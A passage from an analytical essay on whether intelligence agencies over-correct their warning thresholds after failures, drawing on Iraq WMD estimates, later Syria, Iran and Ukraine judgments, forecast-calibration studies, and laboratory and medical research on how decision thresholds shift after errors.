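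The Committee of Privy Counsellors reached a similar conclusion about Britain without naming 1991. It "detected a tendency for assessments to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors", and found that past underestimates had a more lasting effect than past overestimates, although both deserved attention. The committee also described how an overreaction can sustain itself. British analysts sometimes had good reason to adopt a worst-case figure, and usually labelled it as one, but later papers repeated the figure without the warning. Iraq's declarations then fell short of the figure, which looked like more evidence of cheating.

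Britain's nuclear assessments were an exception. The 1991 surprise was about nuclear weapons, so overlearning should have distorted these assessments most. But the committee thought they were the best of Britain's work on Iraq, partly because they identified where and why earlier assessments had been wrong. The surprise evidently did not affect every group of analysts in the same way.

### Eleven years of nuclear estimates

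The American judgments on Iraq's nuclear program, as the WMD Commission traces them, can be set against the dates of the two shocks.

| Date | What the agencies said |
|---|---|
| November 1990 | Iraq is unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s |
| 1993 | Iraq will speed up its efforts if sanctions end, and especially if inspections end (most agencies) |
| 1994 | Iraq is determined to rebuild its program in secret but has not begun |
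| October 1997 | Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb; no firm evidence that it has started |
| 1999 | Still no specific evidence, but more opportunity now that the inspectors have left |
| December 2000 | Iraq does not appear to have taken major steps |
| Spring 2001 | Iraq is buying tubes that are most likely for centrifuges (CIA) |
| October 2002 | Iraq is rebuilding its program (most agencies, with moderate confidence) |

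For nine years after the Gulf War, the agencies suspected Iraq's intentions but kept reporting that it had not restarted its nuclear program. If the surprise of 1991 had made them ready to raise an alarm on weak evidence, they would have done so sooner. They did express doubt in the 1997 assessment, where analysts wrote that they could not be certain whether the five to seven years Iraq would need to build a bomb had already begun. Six years had passed since the war, so they could not rule out that a bomb was nearly ready.

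American agencies gave no warning before India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. That July, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, then a former secretary of defense, warned that North Korea, Iran and Iraq were developing long-range missiles faster than expected and in ways the agencies might not detect, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* recounts. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was deeply skeptical. According to the Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions*, the commission concluded that such countries could threaten the United States about five years after deciding to, or ten in Iraq's case, and that the United States might not know of the decision for several of those years. Like the 1997 reasoning about Iraq's bomb, this warning counted the years from a decision that nobody could date, which makes both hard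 to prove wrong.

Greg Thielmann, who had worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, argues in *Rumsfeld Reprise?* that the missile report foreshadowed the Iraq controversy because Rumsfeld preferred unlikely worst cases to the considered views of professionals. That connects the two episodes through Rumsfeld and his method, but it does not show that the report changed how analysts judged Iraq. Only timing connects the Indian tests to Iraq, and it is not very persuasive, because in December 2000, two and a half years after the tests, the agencies still saw no major steps toward an Iraqi bomb.

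The order for aluminum tubes changed the nuclear judgment. The CIA decided in the spring of 2001 that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges, so September 11 cannot have caused that decision. A watcher with a low threshold stays quiet until something suspicious comes in, then raises the alarm at once. This describes the CIA fairly well, and the Energy Department too. Energy's analysts doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges but worried about Iraq's other purchases, and the commission connects those worries to the agencies' history of underestimating Iraq.

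The surprise of 1991 cannot fully explain why the wording hardened in 2002, because analysts already remembered it in 1999, when their estimates were still cautious. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the joint estimates, later wrote that during 2002 analysts had begun to fear "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". That fear grew after September 11, and the attacks may well have revived it, though people often quote the passage as evidence for the older explanation. The passage is also the agencies' own account of their error, and citing a past miss reflects better on them than most excuses would.

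Alarm over biological weapons rose in 2000 and again in October 2001, while the large change on chemical weapons came only in 2002. Each of the three judgments rose when new reports on its subject came in, whereas a general fear of another miss should have raised them all at about the same time. Jervis thinks such reports explain much of the difference between the Clinton-era and Bush-era estimates, though he notes that this difference was smaller than the gap between either set and the truth.

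The Carnegie Endowment (2004) objected that every change in 2002 described "a more dire threat", and asked how anything but political pressure could explain this. Errors that all go the same way are unlikely to be random. But a lower threshold would produce them whether it came from pressure, the memory of 1991 or the fear of another September 11, and so would a shared belief that Iraq was hiding weapons.

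Comparing foreign intelligence services helps to separate these causes. Bobbitt names the French, German and Russian services among those that shared the mistaken belief. None of these countries was the target on September 11, but Iraq had surprised all their services in 1991. The reports that services passed to one another may also explain part of the agreement. Foreign assessments of the tubes were on balance more guarded. British analysts thought the tubes would suit a centrifuge with some modifications, but noted that no definitive intelligence tied them to a nuclear program. The belief that Iraq had weapons therefore did not depend on the September 11 attacks. The attacks may have contributed to the greater American certainty, although the CIA had committed itself to its view of the tubes before September 11.

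### What is left for September 11

The attacks most clearly affected the people who read the intelligence. In March 2002 Peter Ricketts, the political director of the British Foreign Office, advised his minister that what had changed was "not the pace of Saddam Hussein's WMD programmes, but our tolerance of them". He added that even the best survey of the programmes would not show much recent progress, according to HeraldNet's *Excerpts from the Downing Street memos*. Three days later, in *The Straw Letter*, the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told Prime Minister Tony Blair that the threat from Iraq had "not worsened as a result of 11 September", but that international tolerance of it had fallen, especially in the United States.

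Rumsfeld, by then secretary of defense again, told Congress something similar in July 2003. In testimony quoted in PBS NewsHour's *Rumsfeld Defends Pre- and Post-Iraq War Actions* (2003), he said the coalition had acted because it saw "the existing evidence in a new light" through the experience of September 11, not because it had "dramatic new evidence".

The phrase "new light" could refer to a change in the threshold for acting or in the reading of the evidence. September 11 could reasonably change how much harm an official expected from a missed threat, and therefore how likely a threat had to be before he acted. But al-Qaeda's attack was not evidence of what Iraq wanted its tubes for, or of how often a country without weapons would buy them. If officials thought the tubes were more likely to be centrifuge parts because of the attack, that inference was a mistake.

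Officials are also much harder to reassure when a missed threat would do more harm. In the earlier example, the analyst was 80% sure that Iraq had weapons, and each search had a 20% chance of finding any that existed. Starting from that estimate, it takes seven empty searches to reassure an official who will act only if the probability is above 50%, and 27 to reassure one who will act at 1%, the threshold attributed to Vice President Cheney. If Iraq hides weapons so well that each search has only a 5% chance, the numbers are 28 and 117. Jervis notes that intelligence had a much smaller role in President Bush's own argument, which was that Saddam was a tyrant who might one day give such weapons to terrorists and that this risk was unacceptable after September 11. That argument depends more on the character of the regime than on anything spies or satellites could report.

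Officials moved ahead of the intelligence estimates. Jervis dates Bush's turn toward war to the winter of 2001–2, several months before the agencies' wording was at its strongest. Before the agencies had completed their National Intelligence Estimate, Cheney said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, as the Arms Control Association points out. In Britain, the Committee of Privy Counsellors found no recent intelligence that would by itself have made Iraq a more immediate concern than some other countries.

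This finding also limits what September 11 can explain. If the attacks made officials less tolerant of hostile states with dangerous weapons, that should have applied to Iran and North Korea too. Straw saw the difficulty and told Blair that it would take much work to show why military action was so much more justified against Iraq. He relied on Iraq's record of invading a neighbor and using such weapons, which it had done more than ten years earlier.

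Among analysts, the fear of another miss is best documented in the CIA's terrorism analysis office, which had reason to feel it. The office's deputy director told Senate investigators about feeling intense pressure before the war "to ensure we got this one right", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. Officials kept sending analysts back to old reports to look for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda that they might have overlooked, but the analysts did not report a working partnership.

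September 11 probably affected the agencies' judgments on weapons mostly through the officials they served. Jervis suggests that analysts may have wanted to please policymakers more by giving them a firm answer than by agreeing with them, because policymakers disliked reading "on the one hand, on the other hand". The WMD Commission found a more concrete influence, which began in May 2002 when the White House asked the National Intelligence Council for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, four months before senators asked for an estimate. The council would normally write the classified estimate first and derive the public version from it, but this time it worked on both at once, and phrases such as "we assess" disappeared from the key judgments when officials tried to make the texts match.

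The haste had a more ordinary cause, a missed chance to start earlier. On July 22, 2002, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to Tenet asking for an estimate on covert action that would include Iraq's weapons. The CIA's congressional office told the committee that covert action was not a proper subject for such an estimate, and did not pass the request to the officers responsible for weapons. One of those officers later said he could have started work in July if he had known of the senators' interest. The request he did receive came seven weeks later and left him three weeks to finish.

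## Did the agencies become too cautious after Iraq?

If the beta-shift cycle held after 2003, the agencies would have raised their warning threshold because they had just taken heavy blame for a false alarm. They would then have missed threats or described them too timidly. Not all of their best-known judgments since then fit this pattern.

| Case | Judgment | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
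| Syria, 2007 | A building in the desert is a nuclear reactor | High | Very likely right |
| | It belongs to a weapons program | Low | Probably right, never settled |
| Iran, November 2007 | Iran stopped its weapons work in 2003 | High | Largely right |
| | It had not resumed by mid-2007 | Moderate | Right about an organized program, though some work went on |
| Ukraine, early 2022 | Russia will invade | Close to certain by mid-February | Right |
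| | Kyiv could fall within days | None published | Wrong |
| Iran, March 2025 | Iran is not building a weapon | None stated | No public evidence against it |
| Iran, March 2026 | Iran is not rebuilding its enrichment plants | None stated | Open |

### Syria: a reactor, with low confidence

In April 2007 Israeli officials showed the Americans photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but did not know what it was. The photographs showed a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon that makes plutonium for North Korea's bombs. The CIA told President Bush that it had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because nobody had found a plant for extracting the plutonium or any work on a warhead. Bush writes in his memoir *Decision Points*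 (2010) that he told Israel's prime minister he could not justify an attack unless his agencies said it was a weapons program. Israeli jets destroyed the building on September 6. UN inspectors concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

In April 2008, an American official briefing reporters on the case explained why the analysts had rated their confidence low. They believed the reactor was for weapons, because it had no power lines and was a poor design for research, but they had little physical evidence of the rest of a program.

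In 2002 the agencies examined aluminum tubes with the exact dimensions of an Iraqi rocket, and most of them called the purchase compelling evidence of a nuclear program. Five years later they assessed a reactor with no plausible peaceful use and wrote "low confidence". This contrast is the best sign in the public record that weapons analysts demanded more evidence after Iraq, but part of the difference is in the vocabulary. Analytic standards written after Iraq use confidence levels to describe the scope and quality of the information behind a judgment, and according to McClelland, a standard page in the estimates explains this. A judgment can therefore be probable and still carry low confidence, though a president may well take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely".

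Bush learned of the Syrian reactor before it began operating, so the agencies did not miss it despite their caution. Israel bombed the reactor after studying the same photographs, but a Syrian nuclear weapon would have threatened Israel most, so it had good reason to act on less evidence.

### The Iran estimate of 2007

Almost three months after the Israeli raid, the agencies published the main conclusions of a November 2007 NIE, *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. They judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007. In a May 2005 estimate, they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons.

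Critics called the reversal on Iran an overcorrection. Bush wondered in his memoir whether the agencies were trying so hard not to repeat Iraq that they had underestimated Iran. The critics had a good point about the wording. In the estimate's opening sentence, the agencies said that the weapons program had stopped, but a footnote limited "program" to designing a weapon and to secret work on uranium. Iran was openly enriching uranium at the time, and enrichment is the harder part of making a bomb. The agencies also judged that secret enrichment work had probably not restarted by mid-2007. In September 2009, President Obama revealed that Iran was building a hidden enrichment plant at Fordo, near Qom. Iran said that it had begun the plant in the second half of 2007, but satellite images showed construction there in 2006. If work on the plant did begin that early, the agencies missed it or misread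 its purpose.

The agencies' defenders reply that the evidence had changed. In 2007 the United States obtained notes of conversations in which Iranian military officers complained about the halt. Counterintelligence staff tried and failed to show that the notes were a deliberate deception. The agencies still judged with moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open. Later findings have mostly supported the agencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003, that some activities continued afterward, and that there were no credible signs of any after 2009.

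The dates also fit poorly with the idea that the agencies overcorrected. They issued their alarming estimate on Iran in May 2005, two months after the WMD Commission had called them dead wrong about Iraq. If blame alone had raised their threshold, the change should have come then, not two years later, when they had new intelligence. Analysts who mainly feared another false alarm would also have found it easier to write that they did not know than to state with high confidence that Iran's program had stopped.

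### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

The agencies' warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 were the boldest they had given in years. CIA director William Burns went to Moscow in November 2021 to tell the Russians that Washington knew what they were preparing. Officials then declassified a series of findings, including an alleged Russian plan to film a fake attack as a pretext for war. On February 18, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russian troops crossed the border six days later.

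The invasion warnings rule out an extreme fear of false alarms, but they fit either an unchanged threshold or a moderately higher one. The CIA and MI6 had detailed and accurate information on the invasion plans long before the attack, according to a *Guardian* investigation that NDTV summarizes. Evidence that strong would have justified a warning even under a high threshold.

The same services were wrong about how the war would go. According to *A War Foretold*, Silicon Curtain's commentary on the investigation, they expected a swift Russian takeover and underestimated Ukraine's ability to resist. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted to senators in March that he had doubted the Ukrainians'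 will to fight and had been wrong.

Six months earlier the agencies had made the opposite mistake. In the summer of 2021 they expected the Afghan government to survive the American withdrawal for months, but it collapsed in August before the last troops had left. Having just overrated one partner's army, analysts could easily have overcorrected within half a year and underrated the next. Berrier gave a different reason, that the Ukrainians had seemed less ready than they should have been. Russia's army was also far larger on paper. As with September 11 and Iraq, the order of the two mistakes suggests overcorrection but does little to prove it.

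### Warning and being believed

The Iraq estimate could have made foreign governments less likely to believe the 2022 warnings, even if it changed nothing inside the agencies. Governments discount warnings from an agency that they think raises alarms too easily.

When the earlier watcher with a d′ of 1.5 uses the stricter threshold, an alarm is 7.5 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. At the more lenient threshold, it is only 2.7 times as likely. Suppose a European minister initially thinks a Russian invasion is 20% likely. An alarm from a watcher he believes is strict should raise his estimate to 65%, and one from a watcher he believes is lenient should raise it to 40%. If he starts at 5%, because he thinks such a war makes no sense, the figures are 28% and 13%. In this example, a firm belief that Putin would not invade lowers the minister's estimate after an alarm more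 than distrust of the CIA does.

There is some evidence of distrust. Secretary of State Antony Blinken evidently expected it when he laid out the American case on February 17, 2022, to the UN Security Council, which Colin Powell had addressed on Iraq. Blinken acknowledged that some people recalled earlier intelligence that "ultimately did not bear out", and said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. François Heisbourg, a longtime adviser to French officials, told *The Washington Post* that summer that people in Europe did not regard American intelligence as naturally reliable and thought it open to political manipulation.

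However, most of the explanations officials gave were about Russia. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that the Americans had been right. He said his own services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. NDTV's summary of the investigation describes European officials who refused to believe that a full-scale war was possible on their continent in the 21st century. Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, was also skeptical, and he had little reason to think that Washington was inventing a threat to his country. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion.

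Comparing countries does not settle how much Iraq mattered. France and Germany had opposed the Iraq war and doubted the warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, while Poland had sent troops to Iraq and took the warnings seriously. Iraq could explain this difference, but so could Poland's much darker expectations of Russia. Britain is also hard to interpret, because it had made the Iraq mistake alongside the Americans but had its own intelligence on the invasion. Iraq probably made the doubts easier to voice, but there is little evidence that it caused most of them.

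### Iran in 2025 and 2026

For most of the time since 2007, under presidents who wanted very different policies, the agencies have judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran’s Nuclear Advances* records that they still held this view as of September 2024, but also assessed that Iran had taken steps that put it in a better position to build one. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized the program he suspended in 2003. President Trump responded that June, "She's wrong", Roll Call (2026) reports. Days later, American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites.

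Trump said that the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear program. Fortune (2025), citing people familiar with an early Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, reported that the agency had concluded the strikes set the program back by only a few months. The agency also found that the centrifuges were largely intact and that Iran had moved some of its highly enriched uranium beforehand. In August the defense secretary fired the agency's director without a public explanation.

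The agencies' written judgments on Iran did not swing toward alarm after the president rebuked them for being too calm, although the cycle would predict that they would. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026 and killed Khamenei, Gabbard submitted testimony that said Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June 2025 strikes. The finding undercut Trump's case for the war, and she left it out when she spoke to senators, according to AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026). The agencies' estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon was similarly steady. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports an estimate of nine months before the June 2025 strikes, which rose to one year after them and was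 still one year in May 2026.

The agencies have since become more worried about what Iran wants. In June 2026 CIA director John Ratcliffe told Trump that what Iranian officials were saying among themselves about a proposed nuclear deal did not match what they told Washington, according to Axios's reporting in i24NEWS's *Trump* (2026). By July the agencies thought the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, was more interested in a weapon than his father had been. They still saw no move to restart enrichment or weapons work, although Iran had moved centrifuges into a fortified site under Pickaxe Mountain. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*, which relays a *New York Times* report, adds that much of the information about Mojtaba Khamenei's views predated the war.

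So the agencies drew a more alarming conclusion about intentions, partly from old evidence, but did not change their conclusion about activity. They may have lowered their threshold for judging intentions. The change could also be sound reasoning, because a man whose views mattered little before the war now runs the country, and foreign bombs killed his father.

The strongest case that the agencies are too cautious about Iran is that they wait for evidence of a decision to build a weapon before warning of one. A country that already has highly enriched uranium can make that decision in a single meeting, which spies may not hear about for months. In early 2025, Iran needed an estimated nine months to build a weapon, so much of the warning time could have passed before the agencies had enough evidence to warn. They tried to cover this gap by also reporting how well placed Iran was to build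 one, but Trump and Gabbard's exchange shows how easily the finding that Iran was "not building" a weapon can overshadow that reporting.

### Opposite lessons

McClelland thinks terrorism analysts learned to fear misses, while weapons analysts learned to fear false alarms. If he is right, the agencies may not have a single threshold that rises and falls. He thinks the agencies' military origins may reinforce the terrorism analysts' lesson, because soldiers would rather overestimate an enemy than underestimate one. He thinks weapons analysts also fear giving politicians judgments that are easy to push further than the analysts intended.

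The record partly supports his view. The agencies loosened the rule for the terrorist watchlist in 2010, less than three years after weapons analysts had hedged over the Syrian reactor. Iran allows a closer comparison, within one country and one year. In 2026, the agencies held back on Iran's nuclear program, while warnings of Iranian violence went out quickly on weaker evidence. In November, Lillis, Cohen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Iran developing plans for possible dirty bomb or chemical attack in DC* that Iran was developing options for such attacks in Washington, and that officials saw no credible imminent threat.

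In some of these cases the Americans received the warnings. Israel warned several times in the year to August 2026 that Iran meant to assassinate Trump, and American intelligence officials could not independently verify the warnings (Banco, 2026, *US could not verify Israeli warnings of Iran plots against Trump*). One warning came before a secret ruse involving Air Force One in Turkey in July 2026. People who protect a president can act on a warning they only half believe, because the precaution is a small burden.

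That is also the main objection to McClelland's account. Changing a president's travel plans over a false alarm wastes a day, while bombing a country over one can start a war. Two offices that had learned nothing from either disaster but weighed the consequences sensibly would also set a low threshold for plots and a high one for weapons programs. McClelland's account adds the claim that the two offices changed their thresholds in opposite directions. The watchlist guidance documents such a change for terrorism, but the only evidence of one for weapons is the contrast between the tubes and the reactor.

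McClelland also found that analysts can avoid both kinds of blame by using vague words. He searched the unclassified NIEs of the preceding years for the probability words that the agencies had promised to use, such as "unlikely" and "almost certainly", and found few of them. Vaguer words like "could" were much more common, and nobody can score a statement that something could happen as a hit or a false alarm. The 2007 Iran estimate was an exception. It stated a level of confidence for most of its main judgments, which is partly why people can still argue about whether it was right.

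### Forecasts that can be scored

A long list of forecasts with known outcomes might show whether a threshold moved, which individual cases cannot do. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports written between 2005 and 2011 by a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and experts later determined which events had happened.

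The forecasts were very good at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in outcomes. Their main flaw was that the analysts expressed more doubt than their record justified, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

Underconfidence is different from a high warning threshold, although it resembles the caution that the cycle predicts. Underconfident forecasts lie too close to 50% on both sides. An underconfident analyst might give 75% to events that happen 90% of the time, and 10% to events that happen 2% of the time. An official who acts only at 80% would then get too few warnings, and one who acts at 5% would get too many. The cycle is also an unlikely cause of Canada's underconfidence. Canada's assessments of Iraq had been largely correct, so nobody had punished its analysts for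 that false alarm.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, a commentary published with the study, doubted that the questions were hard enough to support general conclusions. The forecasts were mostly short-term, with 59% looking less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. The analysts' answers were almost perfect on more than half of them, which suggests the questions were easy. The experts had rated difficulty after the events, when hindsight makes most things look predictable. Tetlock and Mellers also objected that the scoring method treats overpredicting and underpredicting as equally bad, while the public does not. For example, they wrote that an analyst whose only miss was World War III should not expect praise.

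*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a much larger study by Friedman, found the opposite bias. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were attending one of four institutions, including the US National War College. Each official judged how likely thirty to forty statements were to be true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. They made 63,130 judgments in all.

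When the officials put the chance at 90%, the statement was true 57% of the time. On average, they scored worse than if they had answered 50% to everything, and 96% of them would have done better by being less certain about every answer. Their threshold for judging a statement true was also too low. Statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 points, compared with 33 points for statements they rated 90% likely. A randomly selected group who first spent two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence did noticeably better, but still worse than if they had answered 50% throughout.

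These results conflict less than they appear to. Friedman measured quick survey answers, which he presents as evidence of intuition rather than finished analysis. The Canadian forecasts had gone through an office that would be accountable for them. Overconfident people could well produce underconfident reports if colleagues and superiors remove their bold statements. Members of the public who took one of Friedman's surveys were about as overconfident as the officials, so the officials' overconfidence probably has little to do with what they learned from September 11 or Iraq.

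Neither study can show a shift over time. The Canadian forecasts all date from after the Iraq invasion, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with. Friedman's surveys began twelve years after the invasion, and the questions changed from one group to the next, so a difference between years could come from harder questions or different people. All nineteen groups were overconfident, so the surveys at least show no sign of a shift.

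Nicholas Miller's study *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2022), which Friedman summarizes, comes closest to a test. Miller scored 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from American NIEs and found that the early ones were quite overconfident but that their quality improved over time. That looks like learning rather than swinging between extremes. Extending this record through September 11 and Iraq would require classified estimates and a willingness to grade them. Friedman notes that American agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on their accuracy, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

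## Do people shift their thresholds after an error where the shift can be counted?

Intelligence agencies have released too few scored judgments to show whether an error moved their threshold. Psychologists and medical researchers have far more data, because volunteers and doctors make thousands of similar decisions with recorded results.

### A timid move in the laboratory

Healy and Kubovy (1977), in *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, showed Yale students five-digit numbers that stood for heights in tenths of a millimeter and asked whether each height belonged to a man or a woman. The men's heights averaged about 17,970 and the women's about 16,300, but the two groups overlapped, so 17,000 could be either. In some blocks of 40 heights, half were men's, and in others only a quarter were. The computer displayed which kind of block was coming, quizzed the students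 on it, and showed the right answer after every response.

If both errors are equally bad, a student in the second kind of block should say "man" only when a height is at least three times as likely to be a man's as a woman's. The threshold, measured as this likelihood ratio (β), should rise from 1 to 3. The twelve students' average threshold rose from 1.26 to 1.65, about a quarter of the ideal shift on a logarithmic scale. Twelve others judged whether they had seen a number earlier in the session. They got the same information about how common each answer was, but their threshold did not rise.

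Psychologists have found the same shortfall many times. Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020), in *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, call it "conservatism", meaning that a threshold moves from the neutral position toward the best one but stops short. They report that the shortfall is usually larger when experimenters change the payoffs for each error than when they change how common the signals are. One exception is a 1978 experiment by Healy and Kubovy, which McClelland cites to show that people's thresholds follow the payoffs for errors. McClelland's general point is right, but in most experiments thresholds respond less to payoffs than to how common the signals are.

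*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (Kantner, Vettel and Miller, 2015) imitates security work more closely, by sending 112 California students on a simulated "patrol". The students studied pictures of 70 "suspicious" people, then tried to pick them out of a larger set. In some blocks, calling a person suspicious meant a brief search, and the instructions stressed that nobody dangerous must get through. In others, it meant that guards would hunt the person down and probably injure him, and the instructions stressed that nobody innocent must suffer. The computer-generated people looked so alike that the students could barely tell the suspicious ones from the rest, with a d′ of about 0.13. The sensible policy was therefore to stop almost everyone in the search blocks and almost no one in the others.

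The students moved their thresholds in the right direction, but without feedback they still missed 31% of the suspicious people when misses were the worse error, and accused 39% of the innocent people when false alarms were worse. Money did not help much. In a second experiment, some students earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 20 cents for each error of the worse kind, with no penalty for the other kind. Half the people were suspicious, so a student who always gave the answer that avoided the worse error would have earned 5 cents a picture on average. The error rates imply that students without feedback earned less than half of that.

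Kantner and colleagues think that people are reluctant to follow a rule if it means ignoring evidence, even poor evidence. When they ran a patrol in which students had studied no pictures, the costly errors fell only modestly. In a similar part of the 1978 experiment, volunteers saw rows of dashes in place of the items they would later have to recognize, and their thresholds still did not move far enough.

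Feedback usually reduced the errors that mattered most, but in the first experiment it raised misses by about ten percentage points in the blocks where misses were the worse error. Only 30% of the people the students judged were suspicious, and students who learned this from the feedback apparently started to answer "innocent" more often, against their instructions. When Kantner and colleagues made half the people suspicious, feedback reduced misses as intended. A watcher who seldom finds anything is therefore likely to give fewer warnings over time, even while superiors insist that a miss is unacceptable. Something similar may have happened to the CIA's bin Laden unit after the millennium passed quietly.

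In the experiment by Locke and colleagues, volunteers judged whether a striped pattern tilted left or right and then reported high or low confidence. The experimenters changed how often each tilt occurred and how much a correct answer for each was worth. A larger reward for "right" is a good reason to answer "right" more often, but not to believe that the pattern tilts that way. No volunteer fully separated what an answer was worth from how likely it was to be correct. Some ignored both the rewards and the base rates when they rated their confidence, and others let the rewards raise it. The agencies may have made the second mistake in 2002, if the fear of missing an Iraqi weapon raised their stated confidence.

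These volunteers mostly shifted their thresholds too little, while the agencies in the beta-shift cycle are said to shift theirs too far. Both claims can be true, because the volunteers were given statistics and payoffs, while the agencies faced a disaster and public blame. Medicine offers a better test of how a single bad case affects thresholds.

### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, reduces the risk but can cause severe bleeding. A doctor who prescribes it is in effect warning of a stroke that may never happen. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, searched Ontario health records for doctors with a patient admitted for a serious bleed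 while on warfarin, and for doctors with an untreated patient admitted for a stroke. They compared the last other patient each doctor treated before the event with the first one treated after it.

The table gives the odds that a patient received warfarin after the event, as a multiple of the odds before it.

| Days after the event | A patient bled on warfarin | An untreated patient had a stroke |
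|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 91–180 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 181–270 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 271–360 | 0.72 | 1.23 |

The fall to 0.60 means that the share of patients who received warfarin dropped from 48% to about 36%. The same doctors' prescriptions for an unrelated heart drug did not change significantly, so they had not become warier of prescribing in general. Part of the fall may be a return to the average, since a doctor is more likely to have a patient bleed on warfarin during a spell of heavy prescribing. But the share fell to about the level of the stroke group, where 37% of patients were on warfarin beforehand, and that is probably too far for a return to the average alone.

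None of the changes after a stroke was statistically significant, but the study could reliably detect only a rise of 30% or more in the odds. The estimates for the second half of the year, 1.22 and 1.23, fall just short of that. Doctors may well have reacted to strokes, but more weakly than they reacted to bleeds, so the common retelling that "doctors do not react to strokes" is too strong.

Choudhry and colleagues attribute the difference to regret. A doctor who prescribed the drug feels responsible for the bleed, whereas a stroke in an untreated patient seems to the doctor to be caused by the disease. If so, harm from acting shifts a threshold more than harm from waiting, and a miss like September 11 should have shifted the agencies' thresholds only a little. But Congress and the public held the agencies responsible for the attacks, so the agencies could not regard the miss the way a doctor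 regards an untreated patient's stroke.

Obstetricians are responsible for the outcome whichever delivery method they choose, and their reactions to complications are more even. Manasvini Singh analyzed more than 86,000 births attended by 231 doctors. After a complicated vaginal birth, a doctor was 3.6% more likely to switch to a cesarean for the next patient, and after a complicated cesarean, 3.4% more likely to switch to a vaginal birth, according to AAAS's *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions*. If a cesarean counts as the alarm, the first shift resembles a response to a miss and the second a response to a false alarm. The comparison is loose, because a cesarean with complications may still have been necessary. Singh (2021) also mentions studies in which doctors who had missed an important diagnosis ordered more tests for later patients, so doctors do react to misses they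 recognize as their own.

Child protection is closer to intelligence work, because the public blames social workers for the dangers they miss. Peter Connelly, a 17-month-old London boy, died in August 2007 after months of abuse, although social workers, doctors and police had seen him about 60 times. The case became a national scandal when the trial ended in November 2008. In the year from April 2009, English councils applied to courts to take children into care over a third more often than in the year before, and applications were still rising years later. Many people attributed the rise to the "Baby P effect", after the press's name for him.

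The timing makes it likely that councils lowered their threshold, but, as with the FBI's terrorism leads, some of the rise may reflect more reports, in this case from neighbors and teachers. No one can know how many of the additional children would have come to harm at home, so it is impossible to tell whether councils were too slow to act before the scandal or too quick after it.

### How long a shift lasts, and whether it goes too far

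The warfarin doctors were still prescribing less nine to twelve months after the bleed. The effect was weakest in the first three months, perhaps because some of them had not yet heard about the bleed. Li and Colby (2021) report in *Physicians’ flawed heuristics in the delivery room* that only the most recent delivery influenced obstetricians, and only if the next birth came within 72 hours.

One plausible reason for the difference is how soon the next case arrives. An obstetrician will probably attend an uneventful birth within days, and that replaces the bad memory. A doctor with only a few heart patients may go for months without one who does well on warfarin, and when a patient avoids a stroke, the doctor can't tell whether the drug prevented it. Weapons analysts get even less feedback, since they may learn the truth about a secret program once in ten years. If the speed of feedback matters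 this much, shifts in their thresholds should last for years, as the memory of Iraq's hidden nuclear program seems to have done after 1991.

Whether the doctors overcorrected depends on what they learned from the bad case. Before and after the bleed, more than 90% of the patients in the warfarin study were at high risk of stroke under American guidelines, yet fewer than half of them were receiving the drug. One bleed is some evidence about how dangerous warfarin is, particularly to a doctor who has rarely used it, but large clinical trials had already measured that danger. The doctors were probably prescribing too little before the bleed, and it moved them further from the best threshold.

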